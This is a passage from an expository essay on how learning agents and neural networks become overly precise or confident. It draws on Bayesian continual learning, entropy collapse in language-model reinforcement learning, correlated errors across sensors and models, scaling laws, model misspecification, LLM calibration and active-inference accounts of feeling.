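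Other remedies change the objective. One multiplies each data point's loss by a power of its variance, so that points with high variance don't lose their influence on the best estimate. This also weakens the pressure towards zero variance when errors vanish, but doesn't reverse it. Another trains the best estimate on plain squared error, so that the precision can't interfere with it, but the precision can still become far too high. Jordahn and colleagues note that most of these methods add settings to tune, and often make the best estimate less accurate.

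Jordahn and colleagues propose training the network to make its best estimates first, then fitting the variance on data it hasn't seen. The network makes genuine errors on those data, which stop the variance from collapsing. In tests on small molecules, this method predicted most properties better than five alternatives did. They also found that many existing methods work well if engineers recalibrate the variances on new data after training. Without this step, the variances shrank almost to zero.

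Of these remedies, only new data tie the limit to the actual size of the network's errors. An engineer still has to decide to use such data, and the resulting precision is right only while future data resemble what the engineer set aside.

### Networks that become too certain to learn

A network can also become too precise about its own weights. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. These distributions narrow as the network trains, and the narrower a weight's distribution is, the less further training changes that weight. This protects old knowledge, but it can eventually prevent new learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic remembering.

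Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, show that the precision of a weight grows in proportion to the amount of training if the network never forgets. Their method, MESU, makes the network gradually discard what it learned from all but roughly the last *N* batches of data. The precision of each weight then settles at

prior precision + *N* × precision added by each batch

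This is the formula for a thermometer in a constant room after *N* readings, and the designer sets the ceiling on precision by choosing *N*. If the prior precision is 1 and each batch adds 1, precision after a million batches is 1,000,001 without forgetting, but about 1,001 with forgetting and an *N* of 1,000. MESU changes each weight in proportion to its variance, so forgetting keeps the steps about a thousand times larger in this example.

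Bonnet and colleagues tested this by training small networks on 200 tasks in a row, each requiring them to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way. A Bayesian method without forgetting gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy reached only about 70%. MESU scored 91.4% on the tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% and 87.0% for two established methods that had to be told when each task began.

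In another test, they trained networks on the same ordinary digits for 1,000 passes. The method without forgetting again became far too certain and could no longer tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, while MESU still could. Each pass counted the same images as new evidence, as if someone read a thermometer once and entered the result a thousand times. Forgetting offset this double counting, even though the data never changed and so gave no other reason to forget.

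The problem also affects binary networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A weight becomes more certain as the probability of one value approaches 100%, after which it almost never changes sign. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) extended the digit test to 1,000 tasks and introduced BiMU, a method that makes binary networks forget. The table gives accuracy when the network learned only one task, and average accuracy on the last five of the 1,000.

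| Method | One task | Last five of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BiMU (binary, with forgetting) | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| BayesBiNN (binary, without forgetting) | 93.2% | 41.1% |
| MESU (real-valued, with forgetting) | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| Standard gradient descent (real-valued, no weight precisions) | 96.0% | 66.6% |

The two binary methods were almost equally good at a single task, so the large difference between them arose over the long series. Forgetting explains only part of that difference. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, Cottart and colleagues made BiMU forget so slowly that it kept almost everything, and it still scored 83.7%, compared with 67.9% for BayesBiNN. They attribute the rest to BiMU's rule for how far a weight can move at each step. Standard gradient descent also did badly, although it gives its weights no precisions. It tends to overwrite recent tasks, so a low score at the end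 of a long series isn't always a sign of excess precision.

BiMU is also probably better at preventing this kind of rigidity than at reversing it. It pulls each weight's distribution back towards the prior, but the pull weakens as the weight approaches certainty, so a network that was already rigid would recover slowly.

Some agents can adapt without forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets, under a definition based on its predictions, and finds that approximate learners can benefit from forgetting. In its experiments, too little forgetting slowed adaptation and too much made learning unstable. An exact learner whose model allows for change can give old evidence less weight because that evidence is out of date. Forgetting has a similar effect in a network whose model treats all its data as equally relevant. Engineers do something similar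 when they add process noise to a Kalman filter that wrongly assumes a constant temperature.

### Policies that run out of randomness

Policy precision can also rise during training. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which makes the choices that led to them more likely. The entropy of the model's choices then tends to fall. If it gets close to zero, which is known as entropy collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and can learn little from trying alternatives.

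Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they did something to prevent it. Performance levelled off as the entropy ran out. They fitted the relationship with a simple formula:

*R* = −*a* × *e*^*H* + *b*

Here *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers estimated from the data. As *H* falls to zero, performance rises towards a maximum of *b* − *a*.

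If this formula applied to a choice as simple as the heater example from the first section, performance would be 0.79*a* below its maximum when policy precision (γ) is 1 and entropy is 0.58 nats. The shortfall would be 0.04*a* when γ is 5 and 0.0005*a* when γ is 10. Policy precision could keep rising forever, but almost all the benefit would come early. The formula describes training without measures to preserve entropy, so the maximum isn't a fixed limit on what a model can learn. Cui and colleagues raised it by limiting how much the model learned from the small share of choices that contributed most to the loss of entropy.

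A language model's entropy isn't enough to determine γ, because larger differences between the values of its options would lower entropy just as a higher γ would. These models also don't usually have a hyperprior on γ, so entropy collapse is only a partial guide to what an active inference agent would do.

Some active inference agents adjust γ to their circumstances. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, Poschl (2025) simulated an agent that repeatedly chose between two options. In stable periods, the better option paid off 90% of the time. In volatile periods, it paid off only 70% of the time, and which option was better switched every ten trials. The agent could also ask for a hint, which was right 85% of the time.

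Poschl gave the agent a γ of 4 for stable periods and 2 for volatile ones. The agent had to infer which kind of period it was in, and it averaged the two values, weighting each by how likely it thought that period was, so its γ always stayed between 2 and 4, however confident it became. A simpler agent divided a base value of γ by a number that grew with its uncertainty about which option was better, so its γ could never exceed the base value.

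Poschl then fitted several models to the simulated choices. The model with two settings explained the first agent's choices much better than models in which γ was constant or varied with uncertainty. But most of its advantage came from the changing tendency to ask for hints, and Poschl recovered similar values of γ for the two kinds of period. For the simpler agent, a model with a constant γ did better than the model that had generated the data. An agent's policy precision can thus vary without affecting its choices much, which would make the variation hard to detect from behaviour alone.

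## Does a larger agent have good reason to be more precise?

The predictive networks that learned to classify points on a spiral became far more precise without becoming more accurate. A larger agent might have better reason to be precise because it may know more, but how much more depends on what has grown. It could have more data, more sensors, more copies of itself to consult, more parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned), or more control over its surroundings. The relevant quantity in each case is the justified precision, which is the precision a well-calibrated agent with those resources would have.

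### Thermometers with a shared fault

In the room with a constant temperature, every reading added 1 to the agent's precision because its error was independent of all the others. Real instruments often go wrong together. Suppose an agent averages the readings of *N* thermometers from one factory. Each thermometer's errors have a variance of σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The joint precision is

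*N* ÷ (σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ))

When ρ is 0, the joint precision is *N* ÷ σ², which grows without limit as *N* increases. When ρ is above 0, it levels off at 1 ÷ (ρσ²). The table gives the joint precision when σ² is 1.

| Thermometers, *N* | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 10.0 |

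With a ρ of 0.01, each thermometer's error has two parts. One has a variance of 0.99 and differs between thermometers, so averaging the readings shrinks it. The other has a variance of 0.01 and is the same in all of them, so averaging doesn't reduce it. An agent that overlooked this small correlation would claim a precision of 10,000 from 10,000 thermometers, about a hundred times the correct value.

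Reading one thermometer many times has the same problem if the thermometer has a constant fault. If the agent knows only that the fault has a variance of 0.01, even a million readings can't justify a precision above 100. Adding thermometers from a second factory, with an unrelated fault of the same variance, could raise that limit to 200. Beyond a certain point, an agent gains more from different kinds of sensor than from more of the same kind.

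### Do neurons share their errors?

Neuroscientists have studied this question in the brain, where many neurons respond to the same stimulus and share some of their noise. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. They measured information by how well a simple readout of the neurons could tell one direction of movement from another, which corresponds to precision. Each extra neuron added less information than the one before. When the researchers removed the shared noise by shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

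They fitted the unshuffled data with the formula

information = 1 ÷ (1/(*cN*) + 1/*I*)

where *c* is the information that each neuron would add if there were no limit, and *I* is the limit. This is the thermometer formula in another form, with *c* equal to 1 ÷ (σ²(1 − ρ)) and *I* equal to 1 ÷ (ρσ²). Kafashan and colleagues predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information about direction, although the area contains hundreds of thousands.

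That prediction extrapolates from a few hundred neurons, and a newer analysis of much larger recordings contradicts it. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) used data on 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice and found that shared noise slowed the growth of information but didn't stop it. In one mouse, information grew roughly as *N* to the power of 0.52, so doubling it would take almost four times as many neurons. Unlike the thermometers' shared fault, which looks exactly like a change in temperature, much of the neurons' shared noise can be distinguished from a change in the stimulus, so a good readout can partly discount it.

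This result is an extrapolation too, and it concerns only the cortex. Moosavi and colleagues accept that the eye supplies limited information. As *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains, the cortex receives its input from a smaller group of neurons and inherits their noise, which extra cortical neurons can't average away. An artificial agent with one camera has the same limitation. More processing can help the agent use its images better, but it can't justify more precision than the images support.

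### Do AI models share their errors?

Language models from different companies learn from similar data, so they may make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

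Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) applied the formula for pooled sources to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

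Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But models also get the same questions wrong when the answers are clearer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3. For humans, the limit would be between 3.3 and 10.

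An agent that consulted copies of itself could detect only the errors on which the copies disagreed. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of a model's error such disagreement reveals. They averaged the predictions of groups of similar models, most of which differed only in the random choices made during training. The improvement from averaging shows how much of the error the models don't share. For every tenfold increase in model size, this unshared error fell by 17% to 37%, depending on the family of models, and the error that averaging couldn't remove fell by 32% to 53%.

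Larger models therefore disagree less, as one would expect if they have learned more. But disagreement accounts for a growing share of their total error, so it becomes a better guide to how wrong they are. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes, but that study looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text. The questions that good models still get wrong may be those with an especially plausible wrong answer.

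How much the copies disagree also depends on when they separate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that copies that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully separate models. An agent that made many late copies of itself and treated their agreement as independent evidence would become much too precise.

### What no model can predict

More parameters let a model capture more of the patterns in its data, but some of what it has to predict may have no pattern. Engineers allow for this in scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as it grows. The best-known one is called Chinchilla, after a language model:

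loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and engineers estimate the other quantities by training models of different sizes. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term, *E*, is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and dataset become.

The irreducible loss, *E*, also limits how confident a model can justifiably be. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, so that average can't be lower than *E*. If the predictions are bell-shaped and equally precise, a loss of *x* nats above *E* means a precision of *e*^(−2*x*) times the maximum. That is 14% of the maximum at one nat above *E*, 82% at a tenth of a nat, and 98% at a hundredth. A model already close to the irreducible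 loss can therefore justify very little extra precision by growing.

Nobody can measure *E* directly, so it is hard to say how close today's language models are to it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimates imply about one bit of information per letter of printed English, and that language models later confirmed this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a much lower figure for recent web text, equivalent to about 0.46 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter in English). The two figures describe different texts, and a model's measured loss can only give an upper limit on the true figure.

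The irreducible loss also depends on what the agent can observe. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the next word or part of a word becomes easier to predict when a model can use more of the preceding text. Different types of model show the same pattern, which suggests that it is a property of the text. An agent with a longer memory or more kinds of sensor could therefore have a lower irreducible loss than one that only had more parameters.

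Adding parameters without adding data can make predictions worse. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) extend the Chinchilla formula with a term for overfitting, which grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of different training examples. In their formula, any fixed set of data has a best model size, and a larger model does worse however long it trains. When they trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. The best size depends on the network's design and the training method, but it rises with the amount of data. A larger agent with the same data may therefore deserve less confidence than a smaller one.

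### Confident in a wrong answer

*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* distinguishes prediction error caused by randomness in the world from error caused by flaws in the agent's model of it. Statisticians call such a flaw misspecification when no setting of the model's parameters matches the world. The Kalman filter that assumed a constant temperature in a warming room had this flaw, and so does any agent whose model is too small for its world.

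Suppose a room is at 18 °C all night and 22 °C all day, but the agent's model can hold only one constant temperature. After 10,000 readings, half of them at night, the agent believes the room is at 20 °C, with a precision of 10,000. It expects to be wrong by a hundredth of a degree but is always wrong by about two degrees. A slightly larger model, with separate temperatures for day and night, would solve the problem.

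This is typical of Bayesian learning with a wrong model. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that the agent's belief settles on the best approximation its model contains. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that more data gradually correct a bad prior but generally can't correct a bad model. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the proportion of the agent's ranges that contain the truth can then be arbitrarily far from the stated proportion. The agent in the two-temperature room would give a 95% range about 0.04 degrees wide that would never contain the true temperature.

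An agent can also become certain when the evidence favours neither of its options. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an agent that becomes strongly convinced of one of two equally bad models. For instance, an agent might assume that a fair coin lands on heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 400 million billion to one in favour of one of the two wrong answers. If the balance of heads and tails later reverses, the agent will become just as sure of the other.

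A larger model would fix the problem here by including the possibility of a fair coin, but making the model larger doesn't always work. The same paper cites a case in which the model has infinitely many parameters and the agent still puts most of its belief on a bad answer forever, though which one keeps changing.

### A world bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis casts doubt on whether an agent can outgrow misspecification that comes from having too small a model. Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, summarises a talk on the hypothesis by the researcher Khurram Javed. It holds that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with infinite data. Javed concludes that agents should use methods that need little computation and keep learning.

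*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea mathematically. It defines an agent's capacity as the amount of information about its past that it can retain. An agent at full capacity has to forget something old to retain something new. The world can then seem to keep changing, because new observations keep bringing useful information that the agent doesn't have, even if an agent with unlimited memory would have nothing left to learn. An agent that stops learning in such a world will make avoidable errors.

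One example from Kumar and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off and change at every step according to a simple fixed rule, with no randomness. The agent sees only part of the row, and because Rule 110 can carry out any computation, the hidden part can affect what the agent sees in extremely complicated ways. In experiments, predictions kept improving as networks got deeper. They propose that a good test world should always reward greater capacity, for example by letting an agent with ten times the capacity reduce its error to a tenth.

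In a big world, an agent's size limits its justified precision because whatever it can't model counts as volatility. The morning heating, for example, counted as volatility for an agent that didn't know the timetable. Growing would raise the limit. In a world without true randomness, every finite agent could therefore have a limit even if no single limit applied to all agents.

So far, the hypothesis is only that the world is much bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it must be, because an agent is part of its environment. The paper models the agent as a program running in a small region of an endless environment that can simulate any computation. The region's size limits the agent's memory, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

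Kumar and colleagues also prove that an agent is worse off if it stops learning, but only if its goal is "interactivity", meaning behaviour that is complex but that the agent can predict by learning from its past. In practice, they measure this as how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The proof doesn't show that an agent whose only goal is to know a room's temperature must learn forever. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can settle on a fixed answer when all of its past is equally informative about the future, as in a room with a constant temperature.

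### Making the world easier to predict

An agent can also change the world to fit its predictions. *Cultivating creativity* describes how, in theories of the predictive brain, an agent acts by seeking the inputs it expects, and so makes its beliefs come true. A more capable agent can do this on a larger scale.

Suppose the agent in the drifting room, with a volatility of 0.01 and a thermometer noise variance of 1, wants to forecast the temperature a hundred readings ahead. The drift adds up over that time, so its forecast can have a precision of only about 0.9. If the agent uses a heater and a cooler to return the room to 20 °C after each reading, the drift no longer accumulates, and it can forecast any later temperature with a precision of about 9.5. Its forecast for the next reading already had that precision. The heater and cooler don't improve that forecast, because the agent never knows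 the temperature exactly and the room drifts a little before each reading. Insulation would improve both forecasts. If it cut the volatility to a hundredth of its former level, the ceiling on the precision of the next forecast would rise from 100 to 10,000.

The extreme form of this strategy is the basis of a long-running objection to predictive theories of the mind. If agents act only to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Animals don't, so critics conclude that they must want something besides predictability. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats this objection in a recent book, according to a review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, which defends the theory.

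The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution has given animals expectations about their own condition, such as having enough water and sugar. An animal in a dark room would soon violate these expectations, so the room would be very surprising in this technical sense. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in a dark room, but humans don't, even though the room's inputs would be easy to predict.

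This reply may explain why animals leave the room, but it relies on expectations that evolution gave them. A designer could build an agent that never gets hungry and expects to sit in the dark. If its sensors had no noise, every prediction would be right, and the agent would have good reason to raise its estimate of precision without limit. The reply doesn't rule out such an agent. However, the agent's predictions would cover very little, because it would know almost nothing about the world outside.

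A more ambitious agent would have to control a larger part of the world, which may contain other agents. They can make prediction easier by following traffic rules or timetables, but rivals may benefit from being hard to predict. In a simple game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If a player chooses truly at random, the opponent has nothing to learn, so even an enormous agent has no good reason to give heads more than a 50% chance. If the rival is equally large, neither can count on having a complete model of the other. An agent's own learning can also change its world. Lewandowski and colleagues studied agents that saw only their own actions, and the agents' experience kept changing because they kept changing how they acted.

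### Are larger models better calibrated?

Even if a larger agent could justify more precision, its confidence might be higher or lower than is justified. Researchers test this in language models by measuring calibration, for example by checking whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out a model that ignored the preceding text and always predicted words according to their overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

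Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are usually close to calibrated on that task. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 such models, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. Calibration is worse when the models write text themselves. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the entropy of models' choices as they wrote with their loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model, but the gap between them shrank so slowly with model size that reducing it to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data. The gap shrank faster for computer code.

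Earlier studies often found that larger models were better calibrated when answering questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence estimates hold up when the wording varies. It found only a mild improvement with size, and this improvement depended on the model and on how the researchers measured confidence.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can be better calibrated without being better at judging how confident to be. The models' typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. Larger models were better calibrated because they got more answers right, which brought their accuracy closer to the confidence they would have stated anyway. If this continued, a model whose accuracy rose above its usual stated confidence would become underconfident.

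Later training often has a larger effect than size. Developers train base models further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. One reason is that most tests give no points for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores better on average by guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that another reason may be that models imitate how people express confidence.

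Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect, in addition to the loss of entropy described earlier. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate at mathematics but raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows, and the models studied rarely varied their confidence enough to provide well-calibrated examples.

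A different reward can prevent the problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on models with a few billion parameters. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), produced good calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time gets its best average Brier score by stating 70%.

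Developers can also repair some of the damage afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training a model on examples of correct answers after reinforcement learning restored its calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training aimed at calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 34 percentage points to 14 on familiar kinds of question, and from 47 to 25 on unfamiliar ones. But on the unfamiliar questions, the model became slightly worse at assigning higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

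## Do models that derive feeling from precision limit it themselves?

The limits described so far come from noise, change, training and the agent's size, and would apply whether or not the agent felt anything. Researchers who explain feeling through precision have also written equations for how feeling and precision affect each other. Some of these equations restrain precision, and others let it rise while the feeling fades.

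### Confidence as a feeling

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that infers whether things are going well from how much it trusts its own model for choosing actions. This trust is called policy precision, γ. Because the agent is unsure what γ should be, it has a gamma prior over γ with a mean of 1/β, so a low β means high confidence.

Each policy has two scores. *G* is its expected free energy, where lower is better. *F* measures how badly the policy fits what the agent has observed so far, because active inference agents infer what they are doing in the same way as they infer the temperature. If the agent has no habits, the probabilities of its policies before and after it considers the evidence are

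π, proportional to exp(−γ*G*)

π̄, proportional to exp(−γ*G* − *F*)

The agent then updates its confidence:

affective charge = (π − π̄)·*G*

new β = old β − affective charge

The dot means multiplying each policy's drop in probability by its *G* and adding the results. The charge is positive when the evidence favours policies the agent already rated highly.

Suppose the agent can turn a heater on, with a *G* of 0, or leave it off, with a *G* of 2. It starts with β = 1, so γ is also 1, and it gives "on" a probability of 88%. It then takes a reading that is about 2.7 times as likely if the heater is on, which makes *F* 0 for "on" and 1 for "off". The probability of "off" falls from 11.9% to 4.7%. The charge is twice that drop, or about 0.14, so β falls to 0.86 and γ rises to about 1.17.

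If the reading had favoured "off" by the same ratio, the charge would have been −0.30 and γ would have fallen to 0.77. Here, bad news changes the charge about twice as much as good news, because the agent already expected good news.

Hesp and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated T-shaped maze, where it had to learn which arm held a reward and could check a cue before choosing. As it learned, its confidence rose and it began going straight to the reward. When they moved the reward to the other arm, the agent's valence turned negative and its confidence fell, so it went back to checking the cue. The agent carried its valence from one trial to the next, so it began more cautiously after bad results.

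### Could γ become infinite?

Since γ is 1/β, it would become infinite if the charge equalled β, and a larger charge would make it negative, which is meaningless. With only two options and no habits, the charge can't reach β. It is largest when the evidence completely rules out the worse option, and even then it is at most about 28% of β.

γ can become infinite when the agent has more options. Suppose it has one option with a *G* of 0 and ten with a *G* of 2, and β is 1. The agent gives the best option a probability of only 42%, which leaves much more room for evidence to raise it. If the evidence favours the best option over each of the others by about 17 to 1, the charge is 1 and γ becomes infinite. If the evidence rules out the others completely, the charge is 1.15 and β becomes −0.15. This problem requires at least eight alternatives to the best option.

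The problem comes from doing the calculation only once. Active inference programs often repeat it, using the new γ to recompute both sets of probabilities until the numbers stop changing. As γ rises, the agent becomes nearly certain of the best option before it considers the evidence, so the two sets of probabilities converge and the charge shrinks. When the evidence rules out all ten alternatives, repeating the calculation gives a γ of about 1.8. In the heater example, it gives 1.13 instead of 1.17.

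### Rising confidence, fading charge

This brake slows the growth of γ but doesn't stop it. The table shows the results of the equations when the agent with the heater does the calculation once per trial, carries its β over to the next trial and keeps getting the same evidence.

| Trials so far | γ | Charge on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.014 |
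| 100 | 3.98 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6 | 0.000000006 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of trials adds about 1.5 to γ, so γ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of trials. It has no upper limit, but it grows far more slowly than the precision of a belief about a constant room temperature, which rises in proportion to the number of readings.

If the charge is what the agent feels, the feeling almost disappears while confidence keeps rising. The total is also limited, because the agent subtracts each charge from β, which starts at 1 and stays above zero. The positive charges in an unbroken run of good news therefore add up to less than 1. After a million trials they total about 0.9, and more than half of that comes from the first ten trials. The total can exceed 1 only if something first lowers the agent's confidence.

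Negative charges have no such limit. After a million trials, the agent favors "on" by about 200 million to one. Evidence strong enough to make the odds even would produce a charge of about −1 and reduce γ from 9.6 to about 0.9 in one trial. The negative charge could be much larger if "off" had a much higher *G*.

These totals depend on the scale of *G*. Doubling every *G* and β doubles every charge without changing the agent's choices. It would be odd if that also doubled how strongly the agent felt. Dividing the charge by β removes this dependence on scale, and with two options the result never exceeds 0.28.

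### Two valence states

In Hesp and colleagues' full model, a higher level tracks whether the agent is in a positive or a negative valence state. Each state has its own value of β, and the agent averages these values, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that state. The charge is evidence about which state the agent is in.

This keeps γ within a fixed range. For example, if the positive state had a β of 0.5 and the negative state a β of 2, the agent would start each trial with a γ between 0.5 and 2, however much good news it had received. A positive charge could raise γ further during a trial, to at most about 2.8 with two options, but the next trial would start from the average again. The ceiling depends on the values the designer chose, and a β of 0.0005 for the positive state would allow a γ of 2,000.

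The agent could feel either its valence state or the charge, and neither gives unlimited pleasure from unlimited precision. Hesp and colleagues base valence on expected precision, which is a level, and use the charge to track how that level changes. If the agent feels its valence state, high and steady confidence could feel good indefinitely, but the probability of being in the positive state can't exceed 100%. If it feels the charge, only rising confidence feels good.

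A recent variant replaces this brake with a different one. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that decided how much money to entrust to each of four partners. The agent kept a separate β for each partner and updated it with

affective charge = α × ln(*p* ÷ 0.5)

where *p* is the probability that the agent had given to what the partner actually did, and α sets the strength of the effect. With an α of 1, a correct prediction made with 99% confidence gives a charge of 0.68, and one made with complete certainty gives 0.69. An outcome that the agent considered only 1% likely gives −3.9.

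In this version the charge doesn't fade. A perfectly predictable partner produces a charge of almost 0.69α every time, and γ stops rising only because β has a fixed list of possible values. But Shah and Pashea define this precision as confidence in a model of a partner, not as a felt state. It tracked partners' predictability much more closely than how well they paid, so a partner who cheated reliably could make the agent confident. When a trusted partner suddenly changed, the agent's old confidence could keep affecting its choices.

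### Feeling as falling surprise

Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is the log loss of the agent's model on what it observes. Valence is positive when free energy is falling and neutral when it is constant, whether at a high or low level. High precision alone would therefore feel neither good nor bad. They point to magic tricks and jokes, where the pleasure comes when something puzzling suddenly makes sense.

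On this account, rising precision can feel good if the agent's predictions are accurate enough to justify it. If an agent's predictions are always exactly right, raising its precision from 1 to 100 lowers its surprise by ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats. To keep valence at a constant 0.1 nats per step, its precision would have to grow by 22% at every step, and after 100 steps it would be nearly 500 million times higher. The precision of the error-free agent with the gamma hyperprior rose by only a half with each observation. After a thousand perfect predictions, one more would lower its surprise by only about 0.0005 nats, so its pleasure would fade even though its precision was rising without limit.

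For categorical outcomes, total improvement is limited as well as its rate. Surprise about a coin toss can't fall below zero, so an agent that starts with a surprise of 0.69 nats can improve by at most 0.69 nats net. Surprise about a continuous quantity such as temperature has no lower limit, because probability density has no upper limit.

By this definition, a network with variance collapse could have positive valence during training, because its surprise would fall as it became falsely certain about the training data. The first new data would then produce a far larger negative valence.

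### When mood sets the limit

Joffily and Coricelli also let valence change the agent's uncertainty. After each update, the agent adjusts the variance of its belief:

ln(adjusted variance) = ln(variance) + λ × (change in free energy) − τ

Positive valence means that free energy has fallen, so it lowers the variance and raises precision. Negative valence does the opposite. The number λ sets how sensitive the agent is to its valence, and τ is a constant interpreted as mood.

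They tested this on an agent that had to learn how often a slot machine paid out. The agent assumed that the odds never changed, but during roughly the middle third of its 320 observations, the chance of a payout switched repeatedly between 90% and 10%. With λ and τ both at zero, the agent's variance shrank towards zero and its estimate settled at 50%, so it didn't follow the switches. With a slightly negative mood (a τ of −0.13), the agent followed the switches, and its variance later returned to a stable level. When they also set λ to 0.8, it reacted faster.

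A negative mood works like the covariance inflation that weather forecasters use. A τ of −0.13 divides precision by about 1.14 before every observation. When the machine pays out half the time, each observation adds about 0.25 to the precision of the agent's belief, measured on a log-odds scale, so precision levels off at about 2. With a neutral mood, it would reach about 81 after 320 such observations.

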